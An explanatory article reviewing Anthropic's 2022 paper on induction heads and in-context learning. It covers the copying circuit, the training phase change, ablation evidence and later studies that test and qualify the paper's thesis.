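# In-context Learning and Induction Heads (Olsson et al. 2022)

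## What is an induction head, and how does it work?

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It continues a pattern by copying it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs", attends to the word that followed it, and makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next.

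Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first described induction heads in December 2021, in a toy model with two layers. On 8 March 2022, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, many of the same people made the much larger claim that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformer models (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). They called their evidence preliminary and indirect. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in its input to predict later text better, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. A model can pick up a name, a format or a whole task this way long after its training has ended, which makes its behaviour after a long input hard to anticipate. Olsson and colleagues gave this as one reason for wanting to know the mechanism.

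### Two meanings of in-context learning

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half, and 4.6 nats if it was one in a hundred.

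Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two different things. In the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown and colleagues put a few worked examples of a task into the input, such as English words with their French translations, and checked whether the model could then do a new case. This is few-shot learning, and it is naturally measured by few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model gets the new case right. Kaplan and colleagues, in their work on scaling laws, looked at the loss at each position in ordinary text. Tokens late in a passage are easier to predict than early ones because the model has more preceding text to use, and the size of that improvement also measures learning from context.

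Olsson and colleagues chose falling loss as their measure of in-context learning because it is more general and does not depend on which tasks a researcher picks. They admitted that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. They also noted that falling loss correlates on average with few-shot performance, but a component could still matter a great deal for one and little for the other.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th, so a larger number means more in-context learning. The paper calls this the "in-context learning score", but "token-loss difference" is plainer and harder to confuse with few-shot accuracy. If the average loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4 nats. Since e to the power 0.4 is about 1.5, the model gives the correct 500th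 token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. This ratio compares geometric means, because the averaging is done on logarithms, and single tokens can differ widely from it. The paper's printed formula reverses the subtraction, which would make an improvement negative, but its discussion of the results puts the 50th token first.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of the 50th and 500th tokens was somewhat arbitrary. They measured on stretches of 512 tokens, so the 500th is near the end, and by the 50th a model has usually had enough text to identify the language and the type of document.

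### The two-head circuit

Inside a transformer, each position in the text has a long vector called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token at that position. A stack of layers adds to this vector, and a final step turns the result into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied models without MLP layers. These attention-only models are worse at language but far easier to analyse, and they worked out how induction heads operate by studying one of them.

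An attention head does two jobs with separate sets of weights. The query-key weights determine where the head attends. They produce a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position the head may attend to, and the head attends mostly to the positions where the dot product of query and key is largest. The output-value weights determine which information the head takes from the attended position and how that information changes the scores for the next token.

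In the sequence K R T M K, each letter stands for a token drawn at random. A model that has learned the pattern should predict R next, because R followed the first K. Two attention heads in different layers work together to make this prediction.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it, and adds a record of what it finds there. In the second layer, the induction head is at work on the last K. Its query encodes "K". Its keys, however, come from the records and not from the tokens themselves:

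| Position | Token | Record left by the previous-token head | Matches the query "K"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none | no |
| 2 | R | preceded by K | yes |
| 3 | T | preceded by R | no |
| 4 | M | preceded by T | no |
| 5 | K | preceded by M | no |

The only match is at position 2, so the head attends to R. Its output-value part then copies R, raising R's probability as the next token. If the text continues with R, the head next matches "preceded by R" at position 3 and raises T's probability. By repeating this process, the model can reproduce a whole passage.

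Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the later head's keys depend on an earlier head's output. Heads can also compose through their queries or values, but in the two-layer model the researchers analyzed, the only substantial composition was K-composition between a single previous-token head and several second-layer heads. When the current token has no earlier copy, those second-layer heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and have almost no effect.

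The identity of R affects only what the head copies, not where it attends. The rule therefore works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. This is why Olsson and colleagues describe it as a simple algorithm rather than a memorised table of which words follow which.

Some models reach the same result with a different mechanism, which uses token positions. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of it in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In the sequence K R T M K, an earlier head would attend from the last K to the first K and copy the first K's position, 1, to the last K. The induction head would then shift that number by one in its query and attend to position 2, which holds R. The two heads therefore compose through the induction head's query. This mechanism needs positional information in the residual stream, and Anthropic's own models do not put it there.

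### Why one layer is not enough

A head in the first layer can use only the raw tokens and their positions. When it computes how strongly to attend from the last K to R, R's position does not yet contain the information that K came before it. A head in an earlier layer than the induction head has to add that information.

Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in one-layer models implement a cruder mechanism, "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the probability of a third. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", then "mind" becomes more likely to come next. Many skip-trigrams are a primitive sort of copying. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 were mainly copying heads, which attend to earlier tokens that tend to follow the current one in the training text and make those tokens more likely to come next. An induction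 head instead uses what followed the current token earlier in the same text, which is the only information that helps when the tokens are random.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky 2024) proves the intuition formally. In its version of the task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. A one-layer transformer with h heads, m dimensions and p bits of numerical precision can solve this task on sequences of length n only if h·m·p grows at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only as the logarithm of n.

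In the proof, Alice holds a string of k bits, Bob wants one of them, and only Alice may send a message. Since she does not know which bit he wants, she has to send at least k bits. Together they build a sequence in which Alice's bits fill every second place. Bob fills the places in between with zeros, except for a question mark directly before the bit he wants, and one more question mark ends the sequence. A model that solves the induction task must output Bob's bit at the final question mark. The output of a single attention head is a weighted average over positions, so Alice can add up the terms from her own positions and send Bob the totals, which takes roughly m·p bits per head. If h·m·p were much smaller than k, Bob could learn his bit from a message of fewer than k bits, which is impossible.

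The theorem describes how the required size of a one-layer model grows with input length. It does not by itself rule out a one-layer solution at the size of the small models in the 2022 paper, which have 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and room for 8,192 tokens. Twelve times 768 is 9,216, which already exceeds 8,192 before multiplying by the precision. In practice, however, training does not produce such a solution. Olsson and colleagues saw no induction heads in their standard one-layer models, and Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task but two-layer models were not.

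*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can represent induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens. The best earlier construction with one head per layer needed three layers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) includes the induction head among its worked constructions. These results show what weights can express but don't establish what training produces.

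### A definition by behaviour

Reading a circuit off the weights works in a small attention-only model. In a large model with MLP layers it was beyond what the Anthropic team could do, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do on a test input. The input is a sequence of random tokens, repeated. An induction head is any head that shows two properties on it:

- **Prefix matching:** the head attends to earlier tokens that came right after a copy of the current token.
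- **Copying:** the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

(The paper's own wording for prefix matching, revised in September 2022, reads as if the head attended to the token before the earlier copy. The gloss that follows it, about the token induction would suggest comes next, gives the intended meaning.)

To compute the prefix-matching score, Olsson and colleagues generated 25 random tokens, repeated them four times, and averaged a head's attention to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and compares how much the head raises the logit of the attended token with how much it raises the logits of others. On ordinary text, a plain copying head that attends to plausible next words can look like an induction head, so the team used random tokens, where no next word is more plausible than another. The scores do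 not split heads neatly into two classes, but the team reports a clear subset that scores far above chance. In the small attention-only models, the scores also agree well with measures they computed directly from the weights.

The definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so GPT-2's position-based heads also qualify. Nor does it cover what else a head may do on real text, which matters to the paper's thesis because few passages repeat word for word. The thesis depends on heads following a looser rule, which Olsson and colleagues write as [A*][B*] … [A] → [B], where A* resembles A and B* resembles B in the model's internal representation. If A* is an English word and A is its French equivalent, a head following this rule would find the English word, attend to the one after it, and promote that word's French equivalent. Exact copying is the special case in which the starred and unstarred tokens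 are the same. A head can pass the random-token test, and so meet the definition, without ever following the looser rule.

### Argument 5, and how well the circuit survives testing

Olsson and colleagues make six arguments, and the fifth is based on how the circuit works. If induction heads search the context for earlier cases and copy what came next, then more context gives them more cases to draw on, much as a nearest-neighbour algorithm improves with more data. Loss should therefore fall at later tokens. For small attention-only models, researchers can work out from the weights what the heads will do, without observing their behaviour.

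The weights were checked as follows by Elhage and colleagues. -->

A matrix that copies should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that groups of tokens raise their own scores. In an induction head, this should be true of both the output-value part and the part of the query-key computation that compares the current token with the previous-token head's output. Every induction head in the two-layer model had eigenvalues at the positive extreme in both parts. Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix can have them and still lower the scores of some tokens it should raise. The heads also behaved as predicted on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times.

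Olsson and colleagues also argued by elimination. The only other candidate explanation they could see in a two-layer attention-only model was the plain copying head, but one-layer models also have copying heads and don't show the same in-context learning. They rated Argument 5 as strong evidence that induction heads do some of the in-context learning in small models, and as medium evidence for large ones. They rated it as weak evidence that the heads do most of the in-context learning in small attention-only models, and gave no rating on that claim for other models.

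Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the circuit independently in small two-layer models. In a comment published with the paper, Redwood's Adam Scherlis described replacing a head's attention scores with the idealised pattern that the theory predicts, and comparing the result with the rise in loss from ablating (removing) the head. For the previous-token head, the idealised pattern recovered 99% of that loss difference. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

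A later Redwood study used a harder test, causal scrubbing. In the simple account, an induction head's query comes only from the current token, its key only from the previous-token head, and its value only from the attended token. The researchers replaced the activity reaching the induction heads through all other connections with activity from an unrelated text, then measured how much of the heads' benefit remained on tokens where induction tends to help. When they tested the claims about the query, key and value separately, 51%, 79% and 90% of the benefit remained, compared with 35% when they tested all three together.

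Much of the shortfall came from other heads in the first layer. Several of them attend mostly to the current token or to copies of it. This changes the token's representation in a regular way, and the induction heads rely on the changed version. Allowing for the average effect of those heads brought the figure to 62%, and letting queries and keys draw on the last three tokens brought it to 76%. Leaving the most important first-layer heads untouched gave 91%, but made the hypothesis less specific. More specific versions reached 86% and 89%.

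In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2023) ran a simpler, related test at Redwood on a model of the same design, but with ordinary web text. The minimal circuit explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect, and successive refinements raised this to 48.6%, 55.2% and 73.5%. They scored the absolute change in loss at each token, so errors in opposite directions could not cancel. This probably accounts for part of the gap between the two studies.

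The last of those refinements matters most for the 2022 thesis. One of the two induction heads also promoted tokens simply because they had appeared before, regardless of what had preceded them, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting. An experiment that removes such a head therefore removes the parroting along with the induction. The two-head circuit is real, and its parts do roughly what the 2021 analysis described, but even in a two-layer model the textbook version leaves out much of the heads' input and some of what they do.

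### The six lines of evidence

The full case in Olsson and colleagues consists of these arguments:

1. Macroscopic co-occurrence: a comparison of when induction heads form in training with when in-context learning improves.
2. Macroscopic co-perturbation: a change to the architecture that makes induction heads easier to form, to see whether in-context learning shifts with them.
3. Direct ablation: the removal of individual heads from trained small models.
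4. Specific examples of generality: a search for induction heads in a large model that also do more abstract work.
5. Mechanistic plausibility: the reverse-engineered circuit and its possible extensions.
6. Continuity from small to large models: a comparison of the same measurements across model sizes.

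## What happens in training when induction heads form?

Argument 1 is about timing. Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of 34 models during training, measured the token-loss difference on each snapshot, and gave every attention head a prefix-matching score. In every model with more than one layer, both measures jumped in the same short window early in training. They called this the phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

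### The phase change

The token-loss difference is below 0.15 nats before the phase change and about 0.4 nats after it, where it stays for the rest of training. The main text of the 2022 paper places the phase change at 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, but its details on the small models place it at 1 to 3 billion, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. In the large models, the phase change happens perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training.

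The jump does not depend on the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens. Early in training, loss falls over roughly the first 50 tokens of a text and then levels off. After the phase change, it keeps falling well past the 50th token.

The overall loss curve has a bump in the same window, where loss briefly falls faster. Throughout the rest of training, the curve keeps flattening out. The curve averages over a great many tokens, so most individual skills, such as arithmetic, would barely affect it. A visible bump therefore suggests a broad change in what the model does.

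The team also recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and treated those losses as the coordinates of a point in 10,000-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which these points vary most. Plotting the snapshots along the first two directions shows each model's path through training. In models with two or more layers, the path turns sharply during the phase change. One-layer models form no induction heads and gain little in-context learning, and they show no bump in the loss curve or sharp turn in the path.

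The opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* shows how the phase change affects predictions of single tokens. The phrase "The Dursleys" occurs several times, and the last of its four tokens, "leys", becomes much easier to predict during the phase change. "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" becomes harder to predict, because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and the model now predicts "D". This error is better evidence of induction than the improvement on "leys", since a general improvement at language would not be expected to make "Potter" harder to predict. Olsson and colleagues offer the passage as an illustration, not as systematic evidence.

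### Could something else cause both jumps?

The small models have 200 snapshots each, about one every 50 million tokens, so the timing is well resolved. The six large models have only 14 or 15 each, at doubling intervals. Around the phase change, four of the six have snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion. With snapshots this far apart, two measures can rise between the same pair but at very different times.

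The 34 models are also less independent than their number suggests. The team trained each one once, and all models on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order. However, a second set of small models, trained only on books, went through the same change. According to the main text, the window from 1 to 3 billion tokens matches no scheduled change in the training settings. But according to the details on the small models, the learning rate was still increasing over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with that window.

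A harder problem is that both jumps may share a cause. An induction head works only in combination with a head in an earlier layer. The phase change may be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, which makes several mechanisms possible, including induction heads. In-context learning would then jump just as induction heads form, even if they contributed little to it. Olsson and colleagues raised this objection themselves.

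They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the flat line after the jump. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving through training, so predictions at the 500th must also improve to keep the difference at 0.4 nats, possibly through mechanisms that form later. Function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in the input demonstrate, do appear later in training. More than 75% of the final token-loss difference arises during the phase change, but for these reasons that figure doesn't measure the induction heads' share. The team considered Argument 1 more solid for the phase change than for the end of training. For both small and large models, they rated it as medium, correlational evidence that induction heads do some of the in-context learning, and also that they do most of it.

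### The smeared-key experiment

Argument 2 rests on an intervention in the architecture. Induction normally takes two layers because a token's key has to carry information about the token before it. The "smeared-key" architecture that Olsson and colleagues designed builds this information into every head by replacing each key with a mixture:

k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

On the right-hand side, k_j and k_{j−1} are the ordinary keys at position j and the position before it. The model learns a separate number α for each head, and the logistic function σ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. The head works as usual when the weight is near 1, while a weight near 0 gives each position the key of the token before it. In the sequence K R T M K, R's position then has K's key, so a single layer is enough for the head to query for K from the last position, attend to R, and copy it.

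If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with this modification should go through the phase change, and deeper ones might do so earlier. If they are only one of several large contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The team trained one- and two-layer smeared-key models, and ordinary models for comparison. The one-layer smeared-key model showed the jump, unlike its ordinary counterpart, and the two-layer one showed it earlier than its counterpart did. The main text refers to "two-layer and larger models", but the details list only these two sizes.

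The one-layer result weakens the shared-cause objection, at least for very small models. A one-layer model with modified keys still shows the jump, although it has no second layer whose heads could build on the first, so the jump does not require a general ability to combine heads across layers. A milder form of the objection still applies to large models, which have many more heads. Combinations other than induction could form at the same time and cause much of the jump. The modification is also not perfectly specific to induction, because a key that mixes two neighbouring tokens could help a head follow other rules.

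Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large rise in in-context learning, which allows for other mechanisms in bigger models. They rated Argument 2 as medium evidence for both claims in small models and weak evidence in large ones.

### Why is the change abrupt?

Induction heads might form because the model trains on some decisive batch of text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) tested this idea on Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Pythia is a family of open models with published training data and snapshots. The paper used influence functions, which estimate from gradients how much a single training example affects a chosen quantity, here the strength of an induction head.

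The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. The most influential were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX source and strings of repeated nonsense. These examples were spread evenly across the stretch of training that the researchers analysed and did not cluster where the heads formed. When the researchers replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later, the replacements also worked, and worked better than random ones. Induction heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in that window. Since useful examples appear steadily throughout this stretch, the sudden formation of induction heads must come from the way the model learns.

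Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) had already shown how this can happen in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. They trained two-layer attention-only models on sequences of two labeled handwritten characters, followed by a third character of the same class as one of the two. The model had to give the matching label. Since the labels changed at random between sequences, the model had to read them from the context. Its accuracy first stalled at 50%, as it guessed between the two labels in the sequence, and then jumped to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

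The researchers then repeated the training with parts of the circuit clamped, or fixed from the start at the values a finished circuit would produce. When they clamped the previous-token step, the jump took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they clamped everything except the copying, or everything except the match between query and key, the model learned the remaining part along a smooth or nearly smooth curve. They concluded that the three parts (the previous-token step, the match and the copying) each develop gradually, and that their interaction probably produces the jump.

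A toy model with three numbers shows why the change is abrupt. Suppose the model's output is the product abc, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Under gradient descent, a changes at the rate (1 − abc)·bc. When all three numbers are close to zero, each hardly changes, so the loss stays on a plateau. Once they have grown a little, each speeds up the others and the loss drops quickly. If b and c are instead fixed at 1, a approaches 1 smoothly, with no plateau. But any circuit whose parts are useless without one another could form just as suddenly, so the abruptness does not show which circuits form during the phase change.

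Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved a related result for a simplified two-layer transformer. The input is a list of item-label pairs followed by one of the items, and the model must return that item's label. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each training step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the vectors for items, labels or positions leaves the data distribution unchanged.

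The last assumption accounts for most of the reduction in how many weights can vary independently during training. Since a rotation changes nothing about the data, the average gradient must also keep its form under every rotation. The only matrices with this property are multiples of the identity and, for positions, also multiples of one fixed matrix that links each item's position to its label's. Each block of weights therefore reduces to at most two numbers. With vectors of length 64, the model has 114,688 weights, but training stays within a subspace that has 19 dimensions whatever the vector length. In experiments, only three of the 19 coordinates grew large, those for the previous-token step, the match and the output. Training only those three gave almost the same learning curve.

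Under further assumptions, including that only these three numbers can change, Muşat and colleagues also proved that the output grows first, then the match, and the previous-token step last. This order is possible because, before training, each position attends evenly to everything before it, so each label's position already contains a little information about its item. With N pairs in the context, the correct label's share of this evenly weighted average is proportional to 1/N, and the output step takes time proportional to N. The signal for learning the match is diluted twice, so the match takes time proportional to N², as does the whole induction head.

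### How far the timing depends on the training set-up

In the 2022 paper models of very different sizes go through the phase change after a similar number of tokens. That could suggest a universal timetable, but Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the moment depends on how the text is fed in. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on web text, varied the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context length C, and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They marked the point at which the best prefix-matching score begins its steep rise, and fitted this formula for the number of training tokens at that point:

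N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Predicted and observed values correlate at 0.986. Adding model size to the formula made no significant difference. The formula gives about 46 million training tokens for a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, and about 800 million for Pythia's batch of 1,024 and context of 2,048. When the batch size doubles, the heads form after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. Repeating six of the set-ups with three random seeds gave closely matching times.

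This weakens the agreement between models as evidence in Argument 1. The small models in the 2022 paper shared a batch size and a context length, so the formula predicts a common window, and finding one is little evidence about what the heads do. The formula's estimate for those models is also too early. With a context of 8,192 tokens and batches of about 128 sequences, it gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens, while the observed window starts at about 1 billion. That context is four times longer than any used to fit the formula, and other settings, such as the learning rate, may matter too.

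Longer contexts seem to have opposite effects in the two studies. They delay induction heads in the proof by Muşat and colleagues, but in the experiments by Aoyama and colleagues the heads form after fewer updates. The difference in tasks probably explains this. In the proof, each sequence contains one question, and a longer context only adds wrong answers to choose from. In ordinary text, a longer context also brings more tokens per update and more repetition to learn from.

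Whether induction heads form depends on repetition in the training text. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text generated from the word-pair statistics of web pages, and controlled both the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token (frequency) and how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before (reliability). The fitted boundary for forming induction heads is a reliability of about 37% when 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% when only 1% are. In natural text, changing the share of passages with repeated pairs altered how steeply the heads developed but had no significant effect on when they started to develop. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

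Chen and colleagues also revisited the question behind Argument 2 by changing the training data. When they removed the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, induction heads formed more slowly. Repeating those examples made the heads form faster, while removing or repeating random examples had no such effect. A close variant of the token-loss difference moved in the same direction as the heads each time. This is a useful addition to the smeared-key experiment because it leaves the architecture unchanged. The shared-cause objection remains, since repetitive text could also teach a model other ways of using context, and the researchers concede that hidden confounders are possible. The interventions affected how quickly the heads formed more than their final strength, which was about equal in all versions.

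For larger models there is so far only a rough comparison. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined published snapshots of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion of them for each token. At least three strong induction heads were present by about 6, 23 and 20 billion tokens respectively. (Xu describes the 2022 paper as a study of models with at most 100 million parameters, but its largest had 13 billion.)

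These figures are mostly upper limits on when the heads formed. OLMoE's first public snapshot is at 20 billion tokens, so its heads could have formed at any time before that. In OLMo, two of the final three induction heads had passed Xu's threshold by 10 billion tokens. For Pythia, Xu's main series has no measurements between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but a separate measurement at about 2.1 billion shows a strong induction head, which fits the window of 1 to 3 billion tokens reported in 2022. The comparison cannot show how much of the spread is real, because each model has only one training run and data and architecture partly vary together.

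Xu's more informative finding is that the set of induction heads changed after they first formed. In each model, the heads that first passed the threshold and those that passed it at the end of training overlapped by only about a third. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads lost the pattern almost entirely. This supports Olsson and colleagues' warning that a constant token-loss difference can hide a changing mechanism. One of the two OLMoE heads still contributed to induction after losing the pattern. It had switched to attending to the earlier copy of the current token, which is a step in the position-based mechanism seen in GPT-2. Removing it lowered the model's score on a synthetic induction test by 3.1 percentage points, though the intact model scored only about 4 to 5%.

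## How much in-context learning do induction heads account for?

In Argument 3, Olsson and colleagues test how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning by removing them. They ran more than 50,000 ablations on their small models, each time removing one attention head from one training snapshot and measuring the loss on 10,000 stretches of text.

### Removing heads from small models

Deleting a head also changes where later heads attend, which makes the deleted head's own contribution hard to isolate. Olsson et al. therefore ran the model once to save every attention pattern, then again with one head's output set to zero and all the patterns fixed at their saved values. Removing a previous-token head this way doesn't change where the induction head attends, so the circuit's effect is attributed to the induction head.

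When the attention patterns of an attention-only model are held fixed, its logits are almost exactly a sum of terms from the attention heads, plus one term that depends only on the current token. That term can't use context, so all in-context learning has to come from the heads. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in these models, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing an induction head also moved the model's predictions back towards what they had been before the phase change.

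However, removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference, so "almost all" is not a share of a fixed total. The team's explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or by copying from the context. When an ablation damages the general knowledge, copying helps more, so the difference grows even though the model has become worse.

MLP layers make the results harder to interpret because the heads' effects are no longer additive. Removing a head can shift the inputs to an MLP layer and disrupt its neurons, even if the head did nothing important itself. Removal can also understate a head's importance, because an MLP layer may draw on two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing only one has little effect. The team therefore rated Argument 3 as strong evidence that induction heads do most of the in-context learning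 in small attention-only models, but only medium evidence for small models with MLP layers.

Olsson et al. ran no ablations on the full-scale models, citing the compute required. The number of heads grows roughly as the cube root of the parameter count N, and the compute for each ablation grows as N, so the compute for ablating every head grows as about N^1.33. A model a thousand times larger would need about ten thousand times as much compute.

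### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

Argument 4 uses examples to study large models. The team chose three heads in their 40-layer model that score well for prefix matching on random tokens and also show recognisable behaviour on meaningful text.

| Head | Copying score (−1 to 1) | Prefix-matching score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
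| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head repeats names and whole sentences from earlier in a passage. The translation head works on a sentence given in English, French and German. As the model produces the later versions, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, moving out of sequence where the word order differs. It doesn't always directly raise the score of the correct translation, and the team guessed that later layers process its output.

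For the pattern-matching head, the team made up a task in which each line has two words and a number. A month and an animal get 0, a month and a fruit 1, a colour and an animal 2, and a colour and a fruit 3. "Purple snake" is therefore followed by 2. At the colon before the number, the head mostly attends to earlier lines of the same type. It often skips lines that share a word but belong to another type. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to correct positions, whereas attention spread evenly over four equally common types would put about 25% there. (The paper's table places this head in layer 8 and its text in layer 26.)

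These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, but they can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such heads. The team chose these three of the model's 1,600 heads because they were interesting, and didn't remove them to see how the model would perform without them. Olsson and colleagues presented this argument only as evidence of plausibility.

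### Why do small and large models get the same score?

After the phase change, the token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. But in the GPT-3 paper, larger models were much better at learning from examples in the input. If the token-loss difference measured that ability, it should differ between the two models.

The choice of token positions does not explain the result. The team also measured the drop in loss from various earlier positions to token 8,192, the last in the context, and it still varied only slightly between models. Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, loss falls by a similar amount in models of all sizes. The team suggested that large models need less context because they know more to begin with, and that the same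 0.4 nats is harder to gain from a lower starting loss, but they still found the constancy mysterious.

The score may be constant because the same mechanism does the same job in every model, which would fit the 2022 thesis. Or it may be constant because it mostly measures something even a two-layer model does well, such as copying repeated phrases. In that case, induction heads could account for most of the token-loss difference but matter little for learning a task from examples.

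### Ablations that measure few-shot accuracy

Later researchers mostly tested few-shot accuracy directly. In an early study of the language model OPT-66B, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that up to 70% of the attention heads could be removed with little loss in performance on various tasks. They also found that the important heads partly overlapped with those that scored high on prefix matching.

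Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by replacing each head's output with its average over other text. For comparison, they also removed random heads from the same layers. In one task, the model saw ten labelled examples and had to decide whether four letters repeat a pair, as in X H X H. Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 91.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Removing the top 1% of heads, about ten, lowered it to 59.7%, while removing the same number of random heads lowered it to 85.9%. InternLM2-20B's accuracy fell less, from 88.1% to 73.4%, compared with 86.9% when random heads were removed.

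The effect also appeared on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of heads eliminated 63.8% of the gain from seeing ten examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads. But on hate speech detection, removing the top heads reduced the gain no more than removing random heads did.

Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Accuracy on the letter task fell to 65.3%, nearly as far as when they removed the heads. They took this as evidence that the heads work by induction. But in this task the block also stops the final colon from attending to any earlier label, which would disable a head that attends to labels for some other purpose. Crosbie and Shutova noted that removing one mechanism cannot show whether it is the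 only one that matters.

### Function-vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task the examples demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt identified function-vector heads using a method by Todd and colleagues. If the examples pair countries with their capitals, for instance, the researchers shuffle the capitals to hide the task, then replace one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. A large rise means the head's output conveys the task.

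Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores are still related. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads ranked similarly for function-vector score.

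This relationship could have made induction heads look more important in earlier studies than they are. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks fell more than when they removed random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova's result. They then repeated the ablation but kept any head that was also in the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when the top 2% of induction heads were kept. The difference between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model both kinds of head mattered about equally.

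The results were different for the token-loss difference. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had no noticeably greater effect than removing random heads. This last result is hard to reconcile with Argument 3, but the methods differ. Yin and Steinhardt did not remove heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads, and they did not hold attention patterns fixed.

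In training snapshots of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion). Many function-vector heads had scored high on induction early in training and then lost that behaviour, but no function-vector head became an induction head. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction heads help models learn the function-vector mechanism, which then largely takes over. They also considered that the heads whose induction scores fell may perform several functions at once, which would spread their attention and lower those scores.

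### Does this refute the 2022 claim?

Defenders of the 2022 paper can reply that its thesis was about falling loss at later tokens and not about few-shot accuracy. This is a fair reading of the thesis, and on that measure Yin and Steinhardt's own results favour induction heads in most of their models. (They describe the paper as a study of attention-only models with one to three layers, which leaves out most of its models.)

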